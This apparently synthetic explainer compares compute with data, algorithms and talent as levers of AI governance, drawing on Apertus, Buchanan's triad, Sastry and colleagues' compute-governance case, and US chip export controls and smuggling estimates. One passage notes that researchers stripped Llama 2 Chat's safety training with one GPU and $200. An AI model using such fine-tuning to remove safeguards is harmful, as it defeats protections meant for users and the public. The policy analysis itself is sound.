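# Compute compared with data, algorithms and talent as targets of AI governance

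## What goes into an AI system and what it means to govern an input

Modern AI systems are computer programs that learn from examples. An older generation followed rules that people wrote. IBM's Deep Blue, for example, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied heavily on knowledge that grandmasters supplied. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, gets its abilities from training, which adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts text well. Building such a model takes computing power, a great deal of data, a set of methods, people who know how to combine them, and money.

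AI governance consists of the laws, norms and institutions through which societies try to steer AI. Some of it concerns the finished product, such as what a chatbot may tell its users. Some of it concerns the inputs, because an authority that can limit, monitor or allocate an input gains influence over who builds what. A *lever* is any input or product of AI development that a government can act on to influence the outcome. The lever that has drawn the most interest is computing power, or *compute*, which covers both the calculations that go into training or running AI and the chips and data centres that supply them. Whether it deserves that interest depends on how it compares with the other candidates, which are training data, research knowledge, trained models, researchers and capital.

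### One model from raw text to public use

Apertus, a Swiss language model from 2025, is a useful example because its makers published nearly everything about it. Two technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built it with CSCS, Switzerland's national supercomputing centre.

Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, describe training language models on 15 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one) in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of it in languages other than English. They used only openly available sources and filtered out toxic passages and personal information. They also removed pages whose owners had told AI crawlers to stay away through robots.txt, a file in which websites publish instructions for automated visitors. They applied the owners' preferences as of January 2025 even to copies collected in earlier crawls.

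The next input was the algorithms, meaning the model's design and the procedure that trains it. Apertus is a variant of the transformer, the design that most language models share. The team changed some of its components and the method for updating its parameters, and these changes made training 30 to 40 percent more efficient in trials on small models. Across the field, such gains add up to *algorithmic progress*, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability.

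The team then used the compute for *pre-training*, in which a model predicts each next token in the text and its *weights* are corrected slightly after each batch of predictions. The weights are the numbers learned in training. Together they form a file that holds the model's abilities, and anyone who has the file can copy it. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, and pre-training ran on up to 4,096 GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel.

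The unit for counting this work is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb allows six FLOP per weight per token, so:

6 × 70 billion weights × 15 trillion tokens ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The team's own figure is 6.74 × 10²⁴, over about 6 million GPU-hours, which would keep all 4,096 chips running continuously for about two months. Commercial developers work on a larger scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than a hundred independent experts, pre-training takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

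Pre-training yields a base model that continues text but makes a poor assistant. *Post-training* turns it into a usable one. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward answers that people prefer or that a program can check, as in mathematics. The Apertus team used examples in 149 languages and filtered them by licence. Post-training needs less compute than pre-training and much more human labour, although artificially generated examples are reducing that labour. Some developers also use *distillation*, which means training one model on the outputs of another, to get part of the benefit of someone else's data and research.

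Finally, the developer puts the model into a product, with filters, web access and an interface, and people start to use it. Running a trained model is called *inference*. One answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but the total across all answers is large. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate by Amazon's cloud division that inference made up 90 percent of its machine-learning workload. Developers have since found that models do better in mathematics, coding and science when they work through many intermediate steps before answering. Using more compute per answer to get better answers is called *inference scaling*, and it makes compute matter after release as well as before.

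Apertus is also an *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone may download and run. Unlike most developers, its makers also released the training code and the scripts for rebuilding the data. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot control who runs them or for what purpose.

Each of these steps requires people and money. The Apertus report lists about a hundred people, seventeen of them in a core team. Apertus was trained on a research supercomputer, whereas most private developers rent chips from one of a few large cloud companies.

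### Buchanan's triad

In 2020 Ben Buchanan, then a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), summarized this process for policymakers in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called data, algorithms and computing power the *AI triad*. Computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, as he acknowledged. His contribution was to ask what the division meant for national strategy.

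Buchanan's worked example was GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, designed a model with 175 billion weights, and ran it for days on high-performance computers. *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, his Foreign Affairs article reprinted in Majalla, gives the compute as 3,640 quadrillion calculations per second for a full day. That is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a twentieth of what a Swiss university consortium used five years later.

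Different views about which element matters most lead to different policies. The mapping appears in compact form in *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, a blogger's summary of the CSET paper that mixes in later examples of the blogger's own, so its outline is more trustworthy as a guide to Buchanan than its details:

- If algorithms decide the contest, the scarce resource is the small population of researchers who can invent better ones, and the policy that counts is attracting and keeping them, largely through immigration.
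- If data decides it, the state has a role that companies cannot fill, because governments hold medical records, satellite imagery and intelligence archives. The job is then to curate these, make them available for research, and deal with biases in them before they reach systems that affect people's lives. Data is also less like oil than the slogan has it, since a billion consumer records will not train a system to recognise military targets.
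- If compute decides it, attention moves to the few firms and countries that make advanced chips, and to export controls.

Buchanan chose compute. He granted that China did well in data and algorithms, but argued that Washington gave too little thought to the one element in which the United States and its allies had a structural advantage. In Foreign Affairs, he proposed restricting exports of chips or of the machines that make them, investing in research at home, and giving academics access to compute they could no longer afford. He preferred controls on the machines because he thought China was less likely to produce those on its own, and he warned that cutting off Western chips could help China build its own industry in the long run. Governments can supply compute as well as restrict it, and the United States and Britain have both since set up public programmes that give researchers AI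 computing time.

Talent and capital are not separate elements of the triad, although all three elements depend on them. Sastry and colleagues limit the triad to what they call the technical inputs and add that each of them requires human capital. Their example is the transformer, whose inventors in 2017 had about as much data and compute as others before them but also had a new idea. Other lists include people, such as that of NSCAI, the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which described AI as a stack of interrelated elements and named talent first. The economist Maximilian Kasy counts data, computing power, expertise and energy. The three-part version is still used, as in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Financing the AI Triad* (2026), where money pays for all three elements.

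The omission does little harm when explaining how AI works, but it matters more for governance. A restriction on people or money affects chips, data work and research all at once, so it is broad but hard to aim at one dangerous project. *Outbound investment screening*, which requires a country's own investors to report or forgo investments in certain foreign firms, is one such restriction.

### Controllability and informativeness

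Every input can be assessed on two properties. *Controllability* is how far an authority can stop a given actor from getting or using the input. *Informativeness* is how much the authority can learn from observing it about what someone is building and how dangerous that may be.

A government may be able to learn a lot from something it can't control, or control something it learns little from. An inspector can learn more about a model's dangers by testing its weights than by reading chip invoices, but nobody can recall the weights once the developer has published them. A government can stop a shipment of chips at the border, but a warehouse full of processors looks much the same whether they are training a weapons-relevant model or serving advertisements.

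Much of the difference in how easily AI inputs can be controlled depends on whether they are *rivalrous* and *excludable*, in the economic sense. A good is rivalrous if one party's use prevents others from using it at the same time, and excludable if its holder can reliably keep others from using it. Chips are both. ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute* gives the example of a model that takes ten seconds to answer a question it used to answer in one. No one else can use the chips during those ten seconds. The owner can shut people out by cutting the network connection or the power, so even a hacker who breaks in loses access once the owner notices.

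A file, by contrast, can be copied without leaving anyone with less. If a thousand people download a paper that describes a training method, each has all of it, and deleting the original doesn't remove their copies. Files are excludable, meaning others can be kept from using them, as long as they stay secret. AI companies keep many files secret, but one leak or theft permanently ends that secrecy. The law can punish copying, but less effectively as copies spread. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

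Rivalry and excludability do not settle everything, and a fair comparison of levers needs a wider set of tests:

1. Can an outsider see it? A large data centre draws a great deal of electricity and needs building permits. A private dataset or an idea on a whiteboard leaves no such trace.
2. Can an authority withhold it from one particular actor without withholding it from everybody?
3. Can anyone count it? Chips have rated speeds and a training run has a FLOP total. Skill has no unit. Citation counts, a common stand-in for it, vary by field and favour older researchers.
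4. Do a few suppliers control it? Buchanan wrote in 2020 that Japan, the Netherlands and the United States held more than 90 percent of the market for chip-making equipment. Text on the open web has no such bottleneck.
5. Can a developer replace it with something else? Better algorithms save compute, artificial data stands in for human data, and distillation makes up for part of both.
6. What does control cost in liberty and trade? Limits on where researchers work or what they publish run into privacy and freedom of association and thought. Limits on chips cost firms their sales and invite retaliation, such as China's export controls on raw materials for chipmaking.

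Tracking an input tends to be informative when outsiders can see and count it, and controlling it tends to be feasible when few suppliers make it and an authority can withhold it. Both advantages weaken over time as developers find substitutes, and the burdens of regulating an input determine how far a government is willing to go. Compute is relatively easy to see, count and withhold, and its supply is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues base their case for governing compute mainly on these properties. Most of the disagreement is about how easily compute can be replaced and how burdensome it is to govern.

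### Three aims that call for different levers

How much each test matters depends on the authority's aim. Proposals for governing AI inputs often conflate three aims that have little in common.

The first is to deny a capability to a rival. On 7 October 2022 the United States banned the sale to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI, along with much of the equipment and software for making them. The targets of such a rule are under another government, do not want to comply, and have the money and a strong motive to find substitutes. The authority therefore needs an input that it can physically withhold and that the rival cannot soon make at home. It helps to know what the rival is building, but the policy can work without that knowledge. Denial also tends to be temporary. Buchanan, who went on to advise the Biden White House on AI, said in late 2025 on the ChinaTalk episode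 *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that even on the best defence of the policy, a lead in compute "buys us time", and that a country gains nothing if it wastes that time.

Domestic developers are within reach of the courts, so a regulator can require them to answer questions, but it needs a way of knowing whom to ask and about what. For this purpose, informativeness matters more than physical control. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which his successor revoked in January 2025, told companies to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The 10²⁶ figure was a *training-compute threshold*, a number of FLOP above which a rule applies. Apertus, trained with about a fifteenth as many operations, would have fallen below it.

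Policies that would fail against a rival can still be useful at home. The Apertus team filtered its data partly so that the models would comply with the data provisions of the EU's AI Act, though nobody had blocked its access to the pages it left out. The rule worked because the team meant to obey it, and a developer that did not could easily have used the same pages.

The last aim, enforcing a limit that several countries have agreed on, is the most demanding. Each party suspects the others of cheating and needs evidence it can check for itself, but none wants to reveal commercial or military secrets to an inspector. If someone does cheat, the others need an effective response. Sastry and colleagues sketch two mechanisms that could help: an international registry of AI chips, and physical limits on how many chips can be networked together, which would prevent very large training runs. They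 offer these as illustrations and disagree about which, if any, would be desirable. Both mechanisms depend on objects that stay in one place and that an inspector can count. A treaty limit on training data would have neither advantage, because a forbidden dataset fits on ordinary disks and a country that had promised to delete it could secretly keep a copy.

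## The argument for compute, and how proposals settled on it

In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, published a long case for governing AI through compute, and much of the later debate builds on it or disputes it. They argue that compute largely determines what the most capable models of the day, or *frontier models*, can do, and that governments can govern it more easily than any other input. The case needs both claims, because controlling an input that hardly affects the result would achieve little.

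### Why compute matters for capability

Over thirteen years the compute that developers used to train notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million, doubling roughly every six months. Cheaper chips account for a factor of only about 40 to 90, because the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every two to two and a half years. Most of the remaining growth, a factor of several million, came from developers spending more on larger clusters of chips.

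They spent it because the returns were predictable. Researchers measure a language model's *loss*, which is roughly how badly it predicts the next token, and in many experiments the loss falls with compute along a curve of this form:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here C is the training compute, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to the data. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the loss by the same fraction, so a developer can forecast the gain from a larger run. However, each further gain of equal proportion takes ten times as much compute as the one before, and few organisations can keep paying for that. These *scaling laws* also predict only loss, which is loosely related to what people care about, such as whether a model can write a working program. Some abilities have appeared quite suddenly as models grew, though researchers disagree about how much of the suddenness comes from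 all-or-nothing scoring.

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate how people use AI, as they do with most products, but think such rules alone are too weak against the worst risks. One copy of a model runs on modest hardware, so nobody can find every copy once someone steals or publishes the weights. Even small-scale use of a model can do great harm, for instance by helping someone design a pathogen. They conclude that regulators need to watch development as well, and that compute is the most practical input to watch.

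The group studied only deep learning, the branch of AI that uses the most compute, and concedes that this biases the result. Several members also worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in how governments regulate AI. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues say it is healthy to be suspicious for this reason.

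### The four properties

Sastry and colleagues call compute detectable, excludable, quantifiable and the product of a concentrated supply chain.

Large AI clusters are detectable because they need so much power and space. Amazon's cloud division announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a leading AI chip at the time. A machine holding eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster needs more than 25 megawatts before cooling, storage and networking. The buildings that house such clusters can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. But a satellite image doesn't show what the machines inside are doing, most large data centres hold mainly general-purpose hardware, and a determined government could build one underground.

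Compute is excludable because someone possesses the chips. A company that rents them out can refuse a customer, and it can refuse a particular use if it knows what the use is, though that is often hard to establish. According to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), a cloud company can check a customer's identity fairly easily, but not the customer's account of what the chips are for, and some providers sell "confidential" computing that makes inspection technically impossible. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) gives an example of how traffic can hint at the use: a cluster answering users' questions needs constant internet traffic, whereas a cluster training a model mostly reads data stored on site.

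Quantifiability means that anyone with a few facts can work out the size of a training run:

FLOP = number of chips × seconds × rated speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of their rated speed that chips achieve in practice. Sastry and colleagues use outsiders' estimate that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assume H100 chips rated at 990 trillion operations per second and running at 30 percent utilisation. The training run would then take about 19 million chip-hours, which would cost roughly $100 million to rent. Amazon's 20,000-chip cluster would finish it in about 39 days. Cloud companies already hold most of the records needed for this calculation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) lists the hardware a customer ordered and the hours of use among the data these companies collect for billing.

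A few companies dominate several steps of the AI chip supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips produced for outside customers, and Samsung made the rest. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data-centre GPUs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares this with the nuclear trade. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Data-centre AI chips are also easy to separate from ordinary electronics. In 2022 they made up less than 1 percent of advanced chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.

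Sastry and colleagues rate the other inputs, and the finished model, on the same properties:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

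Data, algorithms and trained models score lower than compute mainly because people can copy them, and talent because it has no unit of measurement. Sastry and colleagues add that restrictions on information tend to constrain law-abiding people much more than foreign or criminal actors.

These ratings are judgements, and compute rates highest in every row partly because the rows are the properties for which the group singled it out. All four concern finding, counting or withholding an input. A fifth row for how much each reveals about danger would probably favour the trained model, since evaluators can test it directly. The group answers that a model can't be tested before it exists, and that planned compute is the best early sign of what it may do.

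### How compute became the default

For a time, data looked like the input that mattered. An influential paper by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira had argued that simple methods do remarkably well given enough data. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) traces how the emphasis moved from data to compute. In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), the AI researcher Rich Sutton observed that methods able to use more computation had repeatedly beaten methods that relied on human insight. Researchers at Baidu and OpenAI fitted scaling laws, and the Chinchilla project then worked out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. A developer's compute budget came to look like a one-number summary of how advanced its systems would be.

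Sastry and colleagues describe Tim Hwang's 2018 work as among the first to explore what compute meant for governance. Buchanan made the case for chips in 2020, calling data "overvalued and overhyped".

The export controls of October 2022 turned the idea into law. Officials at the Commerce Department defined the forbidden chips by total processing power and by the speed of the connections between chips, both of which a manufacturer can state on a specification sheet. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in foreign data centres, so researchers proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their large customers, as banks do. Biden's executive order of October 2023 included such a requirement for foreign customers. It also required companies to report large training runs, and owners of very large clusters to report the clusters' location and computing power. Until then, the government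 had usually learned of a new model when the public did. The administration was worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it chose a quantity of compute as the trigger for reporting. The European Union also put a compute threshold into its AI Act.

In January 2025 the Biden administration went further with its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into tiers, set quotas on advanced chips for many of them, and restricted the export of some model weights. Training compute largely determined which models it covered. The Trump administration revoked the 2023 order that same month and announced within four months that it would rescind the framework too. In December 2025 it approved sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

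Researchers' proposals changed less than policy did. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the proposals increasingly treat compute as a detectable, excludable and quantifiable stand-in for capability, while the main policy instruments rest on the undemonstrated assumption that the necessary technical controls will work.

### What rests on physics and what on convenience

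Part of the argument for targeting compute would hold in any country and under any government. A chip can perform only so many operations per second, has a physical location, and turns electricity into heat. As long as the most capable models need thousands of chips working together, someone has to assemble those chips, and an inspector with access to the site can count them.

The concentration of the chip supply chain and the location of its key firms, by contrast, could change, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, which is why nobody has matched them quickly, but no law of nature limits the world to one supplier or requires the key firms to be in countries friendly to the United States.

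Excludability depends on concentration more than the list of four properties suggests. Only the holder of a chip can switch it off. The US government can keep a chip from a laboratory in Shanghai only because it has influence over the few firms through which the chip would have to pass. If China made equivalent chips in quantity, they would be just as physical and just as easy to withhold, but the power to withhold them would belong to the Chinese government. A policy of denying chips to a rival therefore depends mostly on market conditions, and it gives the rival a reason to change them. A treaty under which inspectors count chips depends much more on chips being physical objects, although counting would still be easier with few manufacturers.

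Existing law also favoured compute. Gupta and Reddie argue that compute-centred policy persists because it suits the way agencies already run export controls, which is to set thresholds, license shipments and audit facilities. Chips fit that routine, whereas intentions, military doctrine and the uses of a model do not. That is a reasonable basis for choosing compute, since a rule that officials know how to enforce is more useful than a better-aimed one that they don't. But Gupta and Reddie object that the fit obscured a change in how officials treated compute, from a practical bottleneck for frontier research to a measure of how dangerous a system is.

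Gupta and Reddie give two military examples that limits on frontier compute would not affect. Ukraine's forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train systems to identify radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. Sastry and colleagues had already accepted that small specialised systems, including military ones, need other approaches, so the examples do little to weaken their argument about frontier models. The examples are a stronger objection to the October 2022 controls, whose declared aim was to slow China's military modernisation. Gupta and Reddie add that because the government never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, nothing stopped the debate from turning into one about sales and diplomacy. When the Commerce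 Department withdrew the diffusion framework, it cited burdens on industry and damage to foreign relations.

### Denying rivals and overseeing developers at home

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts much of the case for targeting compute. He writes that frontier AI needs frontier compute, and that officials can track a physical good far more easily than software. He thinks the export controls worked reasonably well, but expects them to lose their force when China eventually builds its own chip industry. He also thinks such controls tend to expand. Officials began with a narrow list of chips, smugglers and foreign cloud services got around it, and within about two years the government was writing rules for data centres worldwide.

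His main objection concerns domestic use. The controls exist to deny compute to adversaries, and no government wants to deny compute to its own economy. That leaves monitoring, for example through a component on each chip that examines computations and flags malicious ones. Ball grants that this would relieve the developers of open-weight models, who cannot monitor their users. But he thinks it would at the very least put a security hole in every advanced AI chip, and might let the state watch all AI computing. He points to the wiretapping access that US law required telecommunications companies to build, which helped Chinese hackers get into their networks. Monitoring might also drive users to unmonitored hardware, since people can already run sophisticated models on consumer machines.

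Ball would rather regulate the companies. Under his proposal, government-authorised private bodies would certify developers who volunteer for oversight, and certification would protect them from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. He gives compute a small role in domestic policy, for example through faster federal permits for data centres that meet strict cybersecurity standards.

Belfield, one of the lead authors of the 2024 paper, had sketched a domestic scheme seven months before Ball wrote, and it avoids part of this objection. It doesn't ration compute across the economy. It attaches duties to the few companies that carry out frontier training runs, and it would grow in stages:

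1. Companies notify the government before a frontier run. Later they also submit a risk assessment, perhaps modelled on the safety cases that operators of nuclear plants prepare, and eventually they may need approval.
2. They report how they protect the run and the weights from theft, and the standards rise as models improve. When Belfield wrote, no company met the third of the five security levels that the research organisation RAND had defined, the level likely to stop criminal gangs.
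3. Auditors receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres use their chips. An auditor might send cryptographic challenges to random chips. A late reply suggests that a chip is busy with an undeclared run, and the auditor learns nothing about the content of the work.
4. Independent bodies test the finished model, and regulators can hold back its release until the results satisfy them.

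A company that refused to take part would lose permission to accumulate enough advanced chips for a frontier run.

This regulator uses compute both to decide which developers to question and to punish those that refuse to answer. Compute is hard to replace for the first purpose, because a developer has to plan its cluster months before anyone can test the model. It adds less as a punishment, since courts can already fine or stop a company within their jurisdiction. The punishment would matter most against a developer that trained in secret. Catching one would require the audits Belfield describes, which he says might eventually check for tampering with location trackers and secure components on the chips. Ball's worry about on-chip monitoring is a reasonable objection to those checks but a very weak one to notification.

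Belfield's case for the scheme depends on scaling. He expects a training run in 2030 to use perhaps 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and about 5 gigawatts of power, which would leave only five or ten very large companies to regulate. He says the scheme would be much less attractive if scaling stopped paying off, algorithms improved sharply, or developers learned to spread training over many sites.

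### The limits that Sastry and colleagues concede

Algorithmic progress and cheaper hardware steadily weaken compute governance, and spreading training across smaller data centres would make runs harder to spot. Sastry and colleagues reply that although a model as capable as GPT-4 gets cheaper to train, each year's most capable model takes more compute than its predecessor, and only a few developers can afford it. This reply works if the danger comes from having more capable models than others, but not if it comes from a fixed ability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, because people beyond the reach of compute rules will eventually be able to get a model with that ability.

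Some dangerous abilities may not need much compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes very accurately, took less than a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. Small changes to a model also take little compute once its weights are public. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

Sastry and colleagues also list harms that compute governance could cause when it works. Reports on compute use could expose trade secrets or private activity. Switches that let a regulator disable chips remotely would attract attackers, and control over such an important resource would tempt officials and companies to abuse it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) attributes the risk of abuse to the same properties that make compute attractive to regulators. Because compute is easy to measure and withhold, states and firms readily take exclusive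 control of it, and pooling becomes rare. Because of these risks, Sastry and colleagues would exempt consumer hardware and small-scale computing, review thresholds at least once a year, and reserve controls on compute for harms too large to compensate afterwards.

They accept that governments will lose much of this leverage in time. They advise using the compute that remains governable to build defences before the same abilities spread to hardware that nobody can govern.

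## What chip export controls have achieved since 2022

US controls on chip exports to China are the largest test of limiting a country's AI development by restricting its access to compute, and they have run for four years under two presidents.

### What the rules cover and how they changed

The Commerce Department tightened its limits on chip performance in October 2023, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth before April 2025, when the department began to require a licence for the H20 as well. The department relented in July. As IFP, an American think tank, noted at the time, Chinese regulators then banned purchases of the H20, ostensibly to promote domestic chips.

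Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that Washington set in January 2026 for sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, which the Trump administration had approved the month before. Shipments could not exceed half of what Nvidia sold for US use, a third party had to test the chips in the United States, and the government took a 25 percent tariff. By May, Washington had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers.

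Few of the Nvidia H200 chips licensed for sale to China arrived. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* blames a conflict between Washington, which required buyers to use the chips inside China, and Beijing, which told its companies to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. Beijing began admitting small numbers in August, James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Nvidia then booked $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but about 600,000 H200s were still in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland. In November Nvidia stopped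 shipping them and gave no public reason.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad. The October 2023 rule barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not specify whether this covered renting out chips in a Malaysian data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while this remained unclear. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department closed the gap and claimed that such rentals had already been illegal. Under the new rule, Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere will provide a Chinese company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. The rule also formally ended the Biden administration's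 AI diffusion framework.

For most of the four years, then, the controls restricted what Chinese companies could buy much more than what they could use.

### How much compute China has

Researchers usually measure compute in H100 equivalents, a chip's rated speed divided by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same method as Epoch AI, a research institute that has produced most of the public estimates. The measure ignores memory and software, which makes Chinese chips look better than they are.

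Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) divides the chips sold by the main manufacturers among their owners, using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. It finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and that their share had fallen over time. That figure excludes smuggled and rented chips. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that figures for Chinese computing clusters are lower bounds because they include only verified systems.

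Smuggling raises China's share of the world's AI compute, but the share remains small. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.2 million H100 equivalents of legally imported and Chinese-made chips at the end of 2025. Adding Epoch's central estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100 equivalents would bring China to 8 or 9 percent of the world total. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* lists a separate count from customs records, which puts China at about 10 percent of the compute installed since 2022 and the United States at 72 percent.

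The biggest uncertainty is how much compute Chinese companies rent. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* subtracts what American AI developers rent from the total compute of the American cloud companies, and concludes that Chinese companies could be using between 670,000 and 9 million H100 equivalents. At the low end, renting would matter about as much as smuggling. At the high end, most of the compute available to Chinese developers would be abroad, and estimates of what they own would be a poor measure of what they can do.

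### The smuggling estimates

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates chip smuggling to China in two ways. The first method adds up the cases in indictments and investigative journalism, which come to nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. It then discounts them for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, and scales the total up for undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China by the volume each one handles. The two methods give medians of 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents. Combining them gives 660,000, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

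Two cases make up almost nine-tenths of the alleged total. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, though in the indictment they explicitly allege only that $510 million worth reached China. Journalists reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported about 50,000 more chips than Nvidia could find in Megaspeed's data centres. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

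Epoch's smuggling estimate then depends on the detection rate, which it puts at about 25 percent, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. Nobody knows the rate for chips, so the figure is partly borrowed from research on tax evasion and corporate fraud. The estimate is fairly close to two earlier ones, but this is weaker support than it seems because the three are not independent. The first came from CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that, among other checks, found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. ChinaTalk projected that estimate forward to 2025, and Epoch took part of its model of the dealers from it.

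Large-scale smuggling is less in doubt. On 1 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, admitted under oath that some of its chips had been diverted to China, according to *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* in The Business Times. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China.

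### What China can make for itself

Epoch AI projects that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents. Huawei's newest chip has about half the arithmetic speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

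The main bottleneck on Huawei's chip output is high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Epoch estimated that output by working out where the memory for each type of chip would come from. Half of the 2026 chips use a slower kind of memory that Chinese firms already make in quantity. Another 430,000 depend on memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, and only about 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei had to rely on the Chinese supply alone, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

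There is fairly good evidence that the controls on equipment work. Without the most advanced lithography machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC cannot match the density of TSMC's circuits, and Epoch expects that to remain true until at least the end of the decade. But even a small share of a fast-growing total can be a lot of chips, and Huawei's output for 2026 alone is larger than the central estimate of everything smuggled through 2025.

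### Signs of shortage

The clearest sign that Chinese developers are short of compute is how much of it they try to buy. Alibaba asked Washington for about 950,000 chips and got permission for 75,000, according to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*. Alibaba's request alone was nearly as large as all the compute that China had legally acquired by the end of 2025, although a buyer that expects cuts has a reason to ask for more than it needs. Smuggled chips can cost up to twice the manufacturer's price, which few companies would pay if they could buy enough legally.

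*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, from the chip industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that using Huawei's chips delayed the training of the next model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and that DeepSeek still generated most of its answers on Western hardware. This is consistent with Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, which describes Huawei's software as buggy, unstable and poorly documented.

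### Capability has not fallen in step with chips

Chinese developers have stayed close enough to the frontier to alarm Washington despite the controls. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model, and within days the White House accused the company of copying an American model. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, thinks this kind of copying, called distillation, explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe, and that Chinese laboratories do serious research of their own. He also says Chinese open models now handle the majority of the world's AI workloads. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, though revenue understates the use of models that anyone can download for free.

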